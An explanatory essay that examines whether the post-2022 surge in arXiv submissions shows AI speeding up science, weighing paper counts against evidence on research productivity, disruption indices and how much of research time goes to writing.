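# Do Rising Paper Counts Show That AI Is Accelerating Scientific Progress?

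## What paper counts measure and what scientific progress means

Since the 1960s, scholars who study science have used the number of scientific papers as a rough gauge of research activity. That number has climbed steeply since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and language models (AI systems trained on text that can draft, edit and reason in writing and code) came into everyday use. In October 2026, researchers sent a record 42,152 papers to arXiv, the largest website for sharing papers ahead of formal publication, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Some people read the surge as evidence that AI is speeding up science, while others see a flood of text that takes little effort to produce.

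The biologist Avasthi (2026) argues that science has changed pace. She says that someone with AI tools, laboratory automation or software agents that run analyses overnight can now get from a question to a result and on to the next question in days instead of months. If that is right, we should expect more papers. The science blogger telescoper (2026) looked at the same arXiv figures and also attributed most of the growth to AI, but because it is useful for producing boilerplate. The science journalist Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, also described a site swamped with poor work, and objected to inferring progress from publication because the two are different things.

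Dahl (2026), who runs ScholarOne, a system many journals use to receive manuscripts, found both readings plausible and could not tell from the submission data which was right. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of a limit on submissions, Boboris (2026) attributed part of the rise to tools that make "certain aspects of research faster and easier". Much of the dispute is about which aspects these tools speed up or make easier.

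### Papers, preprints and the people who check them

A paper count is the number of manuscripts that researchers submit, post or publish in a period, whatever their content. Submissions, postings and publications give different totals, and one manuscript can count toward all three. Researchers might post it on a website in March, submit it to a journal in April, submit it to a second journal after the first rejects it, and publish it a year later. Journal submissions can therefore rise without any increase in the number of distinct manuscripts, because authors are resubmitting more often.

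A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post publicly before peer review, on arXiv or a similar site such as bioRxiv (biology) or SSRN (mostly social science). The custom is older than the web. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalled in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that in the 1980s the major physics institutes mailed out their new papers each week, but only to their friends because postage cost money. By 1991 string theorists were emailing papers to one another through a list that had become unwieldy, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote scripts to automate it, within a day by Sigurðsson's account.

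Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv. Sigurðsson says that in most cases a moderator glances at the title and abstract, often knows the authors, and lets the paper through, though moderators look more closely at papers by new authors. Their job is to keep out nonsense and papers that belong elsewhere, not to test the findings.

In peer review, a journal editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists in the field, who judge whether the methods are sound and whether the findings are new enough to publish. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. According to Dahl, this process depends on the assumption that authors produced what they submitted, stand behind it, and can defend its claims and explain its methods. Even when that assumption holds, peer review has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that reviewers do not normally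 examine the code behind a paper, although in computational fields most of the science is in the code and the data.

An adopter is a researcher whose manuscripts begin to show statistical signs of language-model use. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch looked for such signs in the titles and abstracts of papers by economists, sociologists and psychologists. They listed words that became abnormally common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "unveil", and kept only those whose frequency had at least tripled between 2022 and 2024. They then flagged researchers who had started to use these words. This method can wrongly flag people who always liked the word "delve", and it can miss researchers who use AI only to write code or search the literature. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures the use of AI for writing but does not show how people use it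 in the rest of their research.

### Where in the research process the counting happens

Research passes through several stages before and after anyone writes a paper. The table follows an invented laboratory that studies enzymes.

| Stage | What happens | What people count |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The laboratory asks whether an enzyme from a soil bacterium can break down a common plastic | Nothing |
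| Design | It chooses temperatures, controls and the number of samples | Nothing |
| Experiment or proof | It runs the trials (a mathematician would look for a proof) | Nothing |
| Analysis | It works out how fast the plastic broke down and how certain the figure is | Nothing |
| Writing | It turns the findings into a manuscript and uploads it | Preprints and journal submissions |
| Review | Specialists read the manuscript and an editor decides | Published papers |
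| Use by others | Other groups repeat the measurement, improve the enzyme or try it in a recycling plant | Citations, often years later |

The order of the stages is simplified. An odd result during analysis may send the laboratory back to the design, and writing often exposes a gap that needs another experiment. But the right-hand column holds for nearly every field, because research enters the paper count only after the writing stage, when finished results have been turned into a manuscript. A better drafting tool can therefore change the count directly, even if nothing else in the laboratory has changed, while a better experimental method changes it only if it eventually leads to more manuscripts.

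Writing is also only one part of the work of producing a paper. According to Filimonovic and colleagues, a typical social science paper involves reviewing the literature, gathering and cleaning data, and conducting analyses before writing and editing. Language models can help with all of these tasks, so we can't tell from a rise in manuscripts alone which ones became easier.

### More papers, more results, faster progress

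People who cite rising paper counts tend to run together three claims:

1. Researchers write more papers.
2. Researchers obtain more results.
3. Knowledge advances faster.

Paper counts can establish that researchers are writing more papers, provided the counts are corrected for resubmissions and for growth in the number of researchers. Attributing any increase to AI requires a further argument, since funding, staffing and career pressure also change from year to year.

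To get from more papers to more results, one has to know what has happened to the substance of a paper, meaning what it adds in new and correct results, apart from how its authors have written it. A simple identity makes the dependence plain. Let N be the number of papers in a year and s the average number of new, correct results in each. The total number of results is then

R = N × s.

If N grows by half and s stays the same, R also grows by half. If s falls by a third in the meantime, R does not grow at all, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. The average can fall because authors divide the same findings among more papers, write up scraps that they would once have left in a drawer, repeat what others already know, or make more mistakes. It can also rise. A laboratory that uses AI to analyse its data more thoroughly may put more into each paper, and its results then grow faster than its paper count.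 So the inference from papers to results needs s to hold roughly steady, and no count of papers can show whether it has. (The identity is itself crude, since it gives a routine measurement and a major discovery the same weight.)

More results do not by themselves show faster progress. Scientific progress here means growth in reliable knowledge that other people can build on or use. Philosophers disagree about what has to grow. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, sets out four answers: theories get closer to the truth, they become better at solving problems, the stock of knowledge accumulates, or understanding increases. The differences matter in hard cases, but by all four standards physicians made progress when they gave up the theory that bad air causes infectious disease and accepted that germs do. None of the four defines progress by the number of papers published.

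In *Scientific Progress* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002), the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto explains that publication counts cannot define progress because they ignore the content of the publications. To judge whether a work contributes to progress, one has to identify the claims it makes or the problems it solves and compare them with what the scientific community knew at the time. Citation counts have a similar defect, since they show that a paper influenced other researchers even if it led them in the wrong direction.

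More results therefore mean faster progress only if they are right, other people can tell that they are right, and they bear on something that somebody wants to understand or do. Sigurðsson expects AI to produce many correct papers that nobody cares about. He also points out that many breakthrough papers in theoretical physics were flawed, and that the ones that lasted are those whose flaws other people later fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of geology before plate tectonics, when geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. They think no number of papers within that framework would have achieved what the new theory did.

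The writing stage still matters. Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, distinguishes what constitutes progress from what promotes it by making it more likely later. A new concept, for example, may promote progress by allowing someone to state a better theory. On Dellsén's account, progress occurs when researchers make results publicly available in a way that allows anyone to understand the subject better, so a sound measurement that stays in a notebook does not qualify. If a laboratory has a backlog of good unpublished findings, a tool that speeds up drafting could therefore bring about progress without any new experiments. This is probably the best case for taking a surge in papers seriously even if AI has only helped with the writing, and its strength depends on how much good work was waiting to be written up.

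### One year's work in four papers or six

Suppose the enzyme laboratory ends the year with twelve sound results, and its head divides them among four papers of three results each. If a language model had helped with the drafting, each paper would have taken less work, and the head might have chosen six papers of two results each, perhaps because two of the students needed a paper of their own. The paper count would have been 50 per cent higher, with the same experiments and the same twelve results.

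Another laboratory, which also used to publish twelve results in four papers, spends the time it saves on drafting doing more experiments, and publishes eighteen results in six papers. Its paper count rises from four to six, just as the first laboratory's did, but only this laboratory has produced more results. A third laboratory starts from the same position, uses AI for its analysis, and publishes eighteen results in four long papers, so its paper count does not change. Even eighteen results might advance knowledge no further than twelve if the additional six are small variations on an enzyme that no one intends to use.

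There is a fair case for publishing the six short papers. Avasthi calls the paper an arbitrary unit inherited from print journals, and argues that a single figure with its data, or an analysis that led nowhere, can help another laboratory months or years before a polished paper would have appeared. But if the size of a paper is arbitrary, the number of papers depends partly on how authors divide their work, which weakens the case for counting papers. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, also sees no harm in more publishing in itself, and asks who will do the checking.

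### Why people count papers anyway

Paper counts are quick to obtain and easy to compare. *Monthly Submissions* (2026), a page on arXiv's website, gives the number of new submissions for every month since August 1991, and anyone can download the data. An analyst can get last month's figure within days and compare it with the same month in any earlier year. No comparable series exists for progress, so people who need an answer now have to rely on indicators such as paper counts. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people can identify true progress only in retrospect, too late for decisions about hiring and promotion. Niiniluoto similarly distinguishes real progress from progress as it appears on the evidence available at the time.

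Universities and funders have long settled for paper counts. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, complains that institutions judge researchers by publication counts, grants and citations because these are easy to measure, and calls them "markers of production, not progress". Judging researchers this way also affects how many papers they publish. Narayanan and Kapoor invoke Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Well before language models arrived, a laboratory head whose next grant depended on the number of papers published had a reason to prefer six papers to four.

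The labour of writing helped keep that temptation in check. Boboris recalls that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce separate papers, and arXiv's moderators had to restrain only the people who went far beyond it. Few researchers would spend weeks on a manuscript unless they thought they had something to report, so a finished manuscript was some evidence, though not proof, of research behind it. Good prose was similar evidence. Data & Society, a research institute, reported that arXiv's moderators now see polished papers, full of citations, that lack substance, and that they can detect this only by reading more closely. A paper count could roughly indicate results as long as the substance of an average paper changed slowly. Easier drafting removes one reason to expect that, so inferring results from the count now requires separate evidence of what the additional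 papers contain.

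## Publication totals set against measures of progress

arXiv received 9,869 new papers in September 2016. According to Boboris, it received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Times Higher Education noted that October's record of 42,152 came despite arXiv's new limit on submissions. But the daily rate was only about 1 per cent higher than in September, which is a day shorter.

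A short calculation puts the recent growth beside the earlier growth. If submissions rise from N₀ to N₁ in t years, the steady annual rate that connects the two figures is

g = (N₁ / N₀)^(1/t) − 1.

Monthly arXiv submissions grew by about 9.6 per cent a year in the eight years to September 2024, and by about 40 per cent a year in the two years since. The doubling time fell from seven and a half years to about two. If the earlier rate had continued from the 20,569 papers received in September 2024, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 in September 2026 (20,569 × 1.096²). It received about 15,700 more than that, or 63 per cent.

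The gap does not depend much on the assumed trend. It is 68 per cent if submissions would otherwise have grown by 8 per cent a year, and 56 per cent if they would have grown by 12 per cent. The choice of 2024 as the dividing line matters more. ChatGPT had been available for almost two years by then, so the earlier growth rate already includes any effect language models had on submissions, and the gap may understate their full effect. Three monthly figures also cannot show when growth sped up or whether it did so suddenly.

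### What the extra papers could consist of

Several changes could explain the gap, with different implications for science. There may be more authors, or each author may be writing more. Each paper may report less. Researchers who used to send their work only to journals may now also post it on arXiv, which raises the count without any new writing. AI has also become a far more popular subject, so people would be writing more papers about it even if nobody used it as a tool.

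AI has boomed as a research subject. Submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻 (2026), who covered arXiv's announcement for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. (Gault (2026), at 404 Media, reported the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole, but Avasthi also gives it for cs.AI alone.) For the rise in cs.AI to explain the whole gap, every other category would have had to stay on its old trend, and cs.AI would have needed about 16 per cent of all submissions in September 2024. The growth elsewhere rules this out, although papers about AI also appear in other categories, such as machine learning and robotics.

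Growth has been much slower in some fields than the total suggests. The economist who blogs as paulgp compared annual growth rates before and after 2024, in a post called *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*:

| Source of papers | Growth per year, 2022–2024 | Growth per year, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
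| National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working papers | 5% | 9% |

A category that doubles in two years grows by about 41 per cent a year, and none of these categories grew nearly that fast. Growth in machine learning, where paulgp expected the largest jump, did not speed up. Timing may explain part of the difference from arXiv's totals, since a surge in summer 2026 would raise the September figures but be missing from any count that stopped earlier. SSRN's growth accelerated more clearly, from about 5 to about 10 per cent a year, but paulgp pieced those figures together from archived web pages and considers them the least reliable.

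Newcomers cannot account for much of the increase in the NBER row, because only economists whom the NBER has appointed can post in its series. Established economists seem to be writing somewhat more, though far less than 40 per cent more each year. For preprint sites in general, Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author per month but gives no number. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors are sending in a large number of low-quality papers. If so, average output per author could rise steeply while most authors write about as much as before.

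arXiv also reports that papers are getting thinner. Its announcement complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of "salami papers", for which authors slice one study into several. It did not estimate how many of the additional papers belong to either kind, and without an estimate nobody can subtract them from the total.

Some apparent surges come from the way people search the data. The blog Not Even Wrong cited a search of hep-th, arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics, that returned 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, reproduced the figures but noticed that the search used the date of each paper's most recent version, and reran it by original submission date. A search by latest version counts a 2023 paper revised in December 2025 under December 2025, so revisions shift papers from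 earlier months to recent ones. paulgp warns that this mistake is easy to make and always biases the result towards a large recent increase. arXiv's own totals in *Monthly Submissions* avoid this bias because they count only new papers.

arXiv's growth has departed sharply from its past trend in many fields, but not all. An unknown share of that growth comes from less substantial papers and a fashionable subject. There is a much longer record on whether a rise of this kind should be expected to speed up science.

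### The production-progress paradox

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, which works out at roughly 5.5 per cent a year. The number of people writing papers grew faster. Between 2000 and 2021, research and development spending rose fourfold in the seven countries that spend the most. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, by any available measure, progress has been constant or has slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox and support it with five lines of evidence.

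Two of the five use Nobel prizes. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries in physics, chemistry and medicine from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones. Matt Clancy looked at how old discoveries were when they won. In 1970, about 90 per cent of the winning work had appeared within the previous 20 years. By 2015, that share had fallen to about 50 per cent.

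Both comparisons are limited because the committees give out roughly the same number of prizes every year. A survey of winners compares only the very best work of each decade, so it cannot show an increase in the number of discoveries just below that standard. The wait for a prize can also grow without science slowing down, if prizeworthy discoveries accumulate faster than committees can honour them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the delay might mean only that people take longer to recognise a transformative discovery.

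New ideas tend to bring new terms, so Staša Milojević counted the distinct phrases in the titles of scientific papers. The count rose until the early 2000s and has stagnated since. This measure doesn't depend on prizes or citations, but it can miss progress that requires no new terms, such as learning much more about a known protein or galaxy.

Economists and other researchers have argued in detail about the remaining two lines of evidence, a study of research productivity and a study of citation patterns. Narayanan and Kapoor say that all five measures have flaws, but that they find the slowdown convincing because every measure indicates one. They are more confident that progress has slowed relative to the number of papers, researchers and dollars than that it has slowed in total. The difference matters because if the share of papers that contain a breakthrough falls by half while the number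 of papers quadruples, the number of breakthroughs still doubles.

### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much growth each researcher produces. They start from an identity that many models of economic growth share:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is therefore

(Ȧ/A) / S,

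where A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its growth rate, and S is the effective number of researchers. Many growth models assume that this ratio stays constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed rate for ever.

Bloom and colleagues tested the assumption for the United States as a whole. They measured Ȧ/A as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. To estimate S, they divided national investment in research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

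Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 23, and research productivity, meaning growth in total factor productivity per effective researcher, fell by a factor of 41. Growth in total factor productivity thus fell to 23/41 of its former rate, or a little over half. Most of the 41-fold decline occurred because the country employed far more researchers without growing any faster, not because discovery collapsed.

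A national figure could mislead if the additional researchers had spread across more products, each still as easy to improve as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined individual technologies, companies and diseases. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Engineers kept up that pace for nearly half a century, but by the end a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease treatments. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies they sampled.

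Bloom and colleagues define ideas as proportional improvements, so a doubling of chip density counts the same whenever it happens. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies density about a million times (2²⁰). The last of those 20 doublings adds roughly half a million times as many transistors to a given area as the first one did (2¹⁹), with 18 times as many researchers. Output per researcher has therefore risen sharply when measured in transistors, even though it has fallen sharply when measured in percentages. Economists have good reason to prefer percentages, because living standards grow that way, but the percentages don't show that the average researcher now discovers less. Bloom and colleagues suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

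The study shows that a very large increase in research effort can coincide with no increase in the rate of growth. This makes it relevant to the paradox, although it does not use paper counts.

### The disruption index

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk took a different approach in a 2023 paper in Nature, which analysed some 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know whether new work replaces what came before it or builds on it, and they used an index of citations called the CD index, for consolidation and disruption. Suppose a paper appears in 1984. One collects the papers from the next five years that cite it, or that cite any of the works in its reference list, and sorts them into three groups:

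- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

CD₅ = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

The score runs from −1 to 1. The idea is that if later researchers cite a paper but not its sources, the paper has made those sources obsolete. If 6 later papers cite only the 1984 paper, 2 cite it along with its sources, and 12 cite only the sources, the score is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2.

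The average score fell over time in every broad field. An earlier version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), reports that scores for papers fell most steeply before 1970. It also reports that titles used a less varied vocabulary over time and combined words in more familiar ways. The data end in 2010, long before researchers could use language models to write papers.

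INSEAD, Park's university, says the finding means that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature. Narayanan and Kapoor read it the same way and describe the number of breakthroughs as roughly constant. So even if the finding is right, it is evidence that disruptive papers are a smaller share of all papers, not that there are fewer of them.

### The dispute over missing references

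If a paper has no references, the formula gives it the maximum score of 1 after a single later citation, because nobody can cite its references and N_B and N_R are therefore both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this effect accounts for most of the reported decline.

Holst and colleagues first noticed that a bug in plotting software had removed the highest disruption scores from two of the original charts, hiding 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1. When they left these out of the analysis, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. In SciSciNet, an open database of papers, 97 per cent of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They checked 100 of these papers at random and found that 93 had references the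 database had failed to record. Such omissions were more common for older papers. On this account, the decline reflects better record-keeping rather than less disruptive science.

Two further checks supported Holst and colleagues. The original study had used a regression to adjust for changes in citation habits. When they added a yes-or-no variable for whether a paper had no references, the share of the variation in papers' scores that the regression explained rose from 15 to 95 per cent. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number that each paper made and received. The average score fell almost exactly as it had in the real data, although random citations carry no information about which papers made others obsolete.

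Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, concede the plotting error but say their analysis always used the complete data. They also raise a serious objection to the critics' database, because about a fifth of the works they could match in it were not research. These included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, 456 For Dummies guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original study's main results, contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had opened and correctly recorded the references for 45 of those 48.

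Park and colleagues still find a decline when they follow the critics' advice. After they removed papers without references from the critics' database, average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' regression to the original data, it fell by 0.082 on the index, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They reject the shuffling test because shuffling largely preserves N_R, which lowers the score in both real and shuffled data. When they used a version of the index without N_R, the real scores fell and the shuffled ones stayed flat.

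Both sides can interpret similar data differently, partly because they use different scales. Most papers score close to zero on the index, so a small change in score moves a paper past many others. By Park and colleagues' own figures, a paper in the middle of the ranking and one at the 93rd percentile differ by 0.082. A decline can therefore look slight on a chart that runs from −1 to 1 but large in percentiles.

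Nature published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026. The critique's 2024 title called dataset artefacts the hidden drivers of the decline, but its Nature title, which Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) cites in full, says they "can partially drive" it. Both sides have been less careful in their publicity. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* still says that almost the entire decline disappears, and Funk told INSEAD that the finding "holds every time". The narrower claims are easier to believe. Missing references probably exaggerated the decline, and some decline probably remains after correcting for them, but its size is uncertain.

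INSEAD also points to more than 100 independent studies that document falling disruptiveness. They deserve some weight, particularly those that do not use citations, but many apply the same index to overlapping databases, so they can share its faults. The count also needs care, since *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, lists the critique by Holst and colleagues because the year effects in their regressions are still negative.

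Cleaner data would not settle what the index measures. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, argues that this alone lowers scores. In the example above, if four of the six authors who cited only the 1984 paper had also cited one of its sources, the score would drop from 0.2 to −0.2, though nobody's opinion of the paper had changed. After correcting for longer reference lists, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), by Larrègue and Gingras, rejects the measure altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a conspicuous failure of the index, which does not class the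 paper on AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive.

Bloom and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for the paradox because it does not depend on citations and holds in chips, crops, medicine and the economy as a whole. But it measures growth in technology and health, which is only part of what scientists are trying to achieve.

### Whether the additional papers were useless

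Kapoor and Narayanan made their argument to two US senators in *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), concluding that "accelerating the production of research will not accelerate innovation". The evidence does not support so strong a claim. The long record shows what happened to average progress per paper or per researcher, but we can't tell whether the additional papers helped without knowing what would have happened without them.

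A hypothetical field used to publish 100 papers a year, ten of which contained a major finding. It now publishes 1,000 a year, and still only ten contain a major finding. Major findings per paper have fallen by 90 per cent. The effect of the 900 additional papers depends on why the number of major findings did not rise with the number of papers.

| Why the average fell | Major findings a year if the field had stayed at 100 papers | Effect of the additional 900 papers |
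|---|---|---|
| The easy findings ran out, and any paper now has a 1 in 100 chance | 1 | They added 9 |
| The ten best papers would have appeared anyway | 10 | None |
| So many papers appear that readers overlook good ones | 12 | They cost 2 |

All three explanations fit the same data. If the easy findings have run out, the field would have nearly stopped without the growth in papers, and more real research would help it.

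Bloom and colleagues lean towards this view. They attribute steady growth to increases in research effort that offset the fall in productivity. They also suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, since a larger workforce uses up the accessible ideas sooner. Even if so, the extra researchers were useful because they found those ideas earlier than a smaller workforce would have.

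Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a shortage of easy findings can explain the slowdown. They argue that better instruments keep opening new fields, each with its own easy questions. They focus more on the possibility that overproduction slows science by rewarding safe papers and, as Johan Chu and James Evans have argued, by keeping attention on work that is already famous. At this point in the essay, they conclude only that AI will make matters worse if overproduction is the cause. The totals are not enough to establish whether it is, because the numbers of papers and researchers grew together throughout the period. A better test would compare fields that faced similar problems but grew at different rates.

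The history also may not apply directly to the present, because more papers may no longer reflect more research effort. In the twentieth century, more papers generally meant more researchers and more funding, the additional effort that sustained growth in Bloom and colleagues' account. If arXiv's recent surge comes mainly from faster drafting, it lacks the added effort that made the earlier increase in papers valuable. The history gives more reason for optimism if AI is also doing some of the experiments, proofs and analysis, since the surge then includes additional research effort.

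A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, objected mainly to the way Narayanan and Kapoor introduced their essay. It opens by citing AI leaders who predict cures for cancer and a century of progress in a decade. The commenter argued that those leaders are talking about future AI that differs greatly from the language models of July 2025, whereas the essay discusses AI much like those models. People can dispute whether and when that future AI will arrive, the commenter added, but the essay does not answer the leaders' prediction. The commenter still thought the essay's actual topic was worth discussing.

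The objection is fair, and it applies to the evidence as well as the introduction. The count of papers ends in 2015, the figures for economic growth in 2014 and the disruption scores in 2010. Throughout those years, people chose the questions, did most of the analysis and wrote the papers, so a field could grow quickly only by recruiting more people. Anyone who applies the paradox to papers written since 2022 has to assume that the relation between papers and progress has stayed the same even though AI now does some of the work.

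## What cheaper writing can do to output and to progress

Suppose language models speed up drafting and editing, but experiments, proofs and analysis take as long as before. If faster writing alone could explain all the additional papers, their number would not be evidence of what AI adds to the rest of research. If it could not, something besides writing speed must have changed.

### The time-share bound

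Imagine a researcher who spends the same number of hours on papers every year, and call the time that one paper takes 1. Let s be the share of that time that goes to writing. (This is not the s of the earlier identity, which stood for results per paper.) If a language model makes writing k times as fast, writing takes s/k, and everything else still takes 1 − s. The number of papers per year therefore rises by a factor of

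1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If writing takes a fifth of the time spent on a paper, doing it twice as fast cuts the total time by 10 per cent and raises output by 11 per cent. Writing ten times as fast raises output by 22 per cent, and even instant writing would raise it by only 25 per cent, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. The time-share bound is the most that output can rise when only one stage of work becomes faster. Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law. The biologist Blekhman applies it to medical research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, arguing that if reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

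The formula also gives the minimum share of time that writing must have taken for output to rise by a proportion g. If writing has become instant, that share is g/(1 + g). If it has only become k times as fast, the share is larger by a factor of k/(k − 1). Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite estimates by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers who adopt language models post 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN. For one group of authors, the estimated gain is 89.3 per cent.

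| Rise in output | Share of time needed if writing is instant | If three times as fast | If twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.2% | 27% | 40% | 53% |
| 59.8% | 37% | 56% | 75% |
| 89.3% | 47% | 71% | 94% |

Careful authors have to read what they submit, so the columns on the right are more realistic than the one for instant writing.

### How much of the work is writing

Good evidence on writing's actual share of research time is scarce. The most detailed comes from a 2013 study by Song and colleagues, who asked 13 surgeons how long they had spent on each part of 171 published studies. *Monetary Equivalent Value (MEV) of a Published Article in Psychology* (Ponterotto, 2019) reproduces the figures. The median study took 177 hours, including 21 for the literature review, 39 to prepare the manuscript, 10 to submit it, and 17 to deal with it after submission. The bound depends on how many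 of these tasks count as writing.

| Tasks that become faster | Share of the 177 hours | Rise in output if twice as fast | If instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the manuscript | 22% | 12% | 28% |
| The above, plus submission and later work on the paper | 37% | 23% | 59% |
| The above, plus the literature review | 49% | 33% | 97% |

The surgeons estimated hours for work dating as far back as 1990. Most of their studies were retrospective, using existing cases instead of new trials. Collecting the data took only 41 hours, so writing probably takes a smaller share of the total time in fields with long experiments.

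An informal survey of about 95 neuroscientists suggests the same. In Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* (2016), the median respondent spent 26 per cent of research time on data analysis and 24 per cent on data collection, more than on writing or any other activity. If writing took just under 24 per cent, making it instant would raise output by at most 32 per cent. The survey also found that people who spent longer writing up results spent longer in review. Pearson Lab wonders whether both reflect ambiguous findings. If so, some of the time recorded as writing is spent working out what the results mean, and a drafting tool would save less of it.

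*The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) gives a much wider estimate, that writing and preparing publications takes 20 to 80 per cent of working time. If that work were instant, paper output could rise by 25 to 400 per cent, which is too wide a range to rule anything out.

Some of the saved time also goes into running the tools. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a ten-day pilot project that left all content creation to AI agents. The project still took about 80 hours of a researcher's time, more than half of it spent building and operating the software that ran the agents.

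On this evidence, faster drafting by itself probably adds 10 to 15 per cent to output and could hardly add more than about 30 per cent. The measured gains are larger.

### Other ways to reach the measured gains

AI may also be helping at other stages. In the surgeons' figures, the literature review, data analysis, manuscript preparation, submission and later work on the paper together took 62 per cent of the time. If each of these took half as long, output would rise by 44 per cent, much more than if manuscript preparation alone became instant. A rise of 36 per cent therefore doesn't require an extraordinary speedup at any stage, as long as AI helps with more than the manuscript.

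Authors may also be putting less research into each paper. If a researcher who used to spend a fifth of her time writing now writes twice as fast and puts a fifth less research into each paper, a paper takes her 0.64 + 0.1 = 0.74 of the time it used to. She publishes 35 per cent more papers, but her total research rises by only 8 per cent. It would have risen by 11 per cent if she had kept the same amount of research in each paper, because she would have had fewer papers to write up.

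Researchers who use AI to finish old drafts could produce a temporary surge in papers. If someone who publishes four papers a year also completes three unfinished manuscripts over two years, their output rises by 37.5 per cent for those two years and then returns to four. Researchers can't distinguish such a surge from a lasting increase if their counts cover only a year or two after adoption.

Co-authorship can raise the number of papers per person without raising the total. If two researchers who each write four papers a year start adding each other's names, each will be credited with eight, although the total is still eight. This can't explain the growth in arXiv's submissions, but it can inflate the results of studies that follow individuals.

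The bound assumes that research hours stay fixed, but they may not. UK academics who also teach spend 14 per cent of their working hours on research, according to Research Professional News' *Figure even lower for teaching staff*. If they moved 5 of every 100 working hours from administration to research, they would have 36 per cent more research time. Adding those research hours by working longer would have the same effect on output.

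Finally, the people who started using language models may have been about to publish more anyway, perhaps because they had just won a grant or were approaching a tenure decision. In that case, AI might not have caused any of the difference.

None of these explanations has to account for the whole increase. Gains of 11 per cent from faster writing, 10 per cent from longer hours and 11 per cent from thinner papers would compound to about 36 per cent more papers.

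### Falling averages and rising totals

Even if many of the additional papers are poor, that doesn't necessarily mean science is getting worse. Suppose 100 papers each contribute 10 units of progress, and another 40 contribute 2 units each. The average contribution falls from 10 units to about 7.7, but total progress rises from 1,000 units to 1,080.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
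| Papers | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| Total value | 1,000 | 1,080 | +8% |
| Average value | 10 | 7.7 | −23% |

Average quality has fallen by almost a quarter because the mix of papers has changed, a composition effect. The papers that people would have written anyway are as good as before, so nothing has been lost. A fall in average quality therefore does not prove that progress is falling. The paper count is also a poor guide to growth in total quality, since the count rose by 40 per cent and the total by only 8 per cent.

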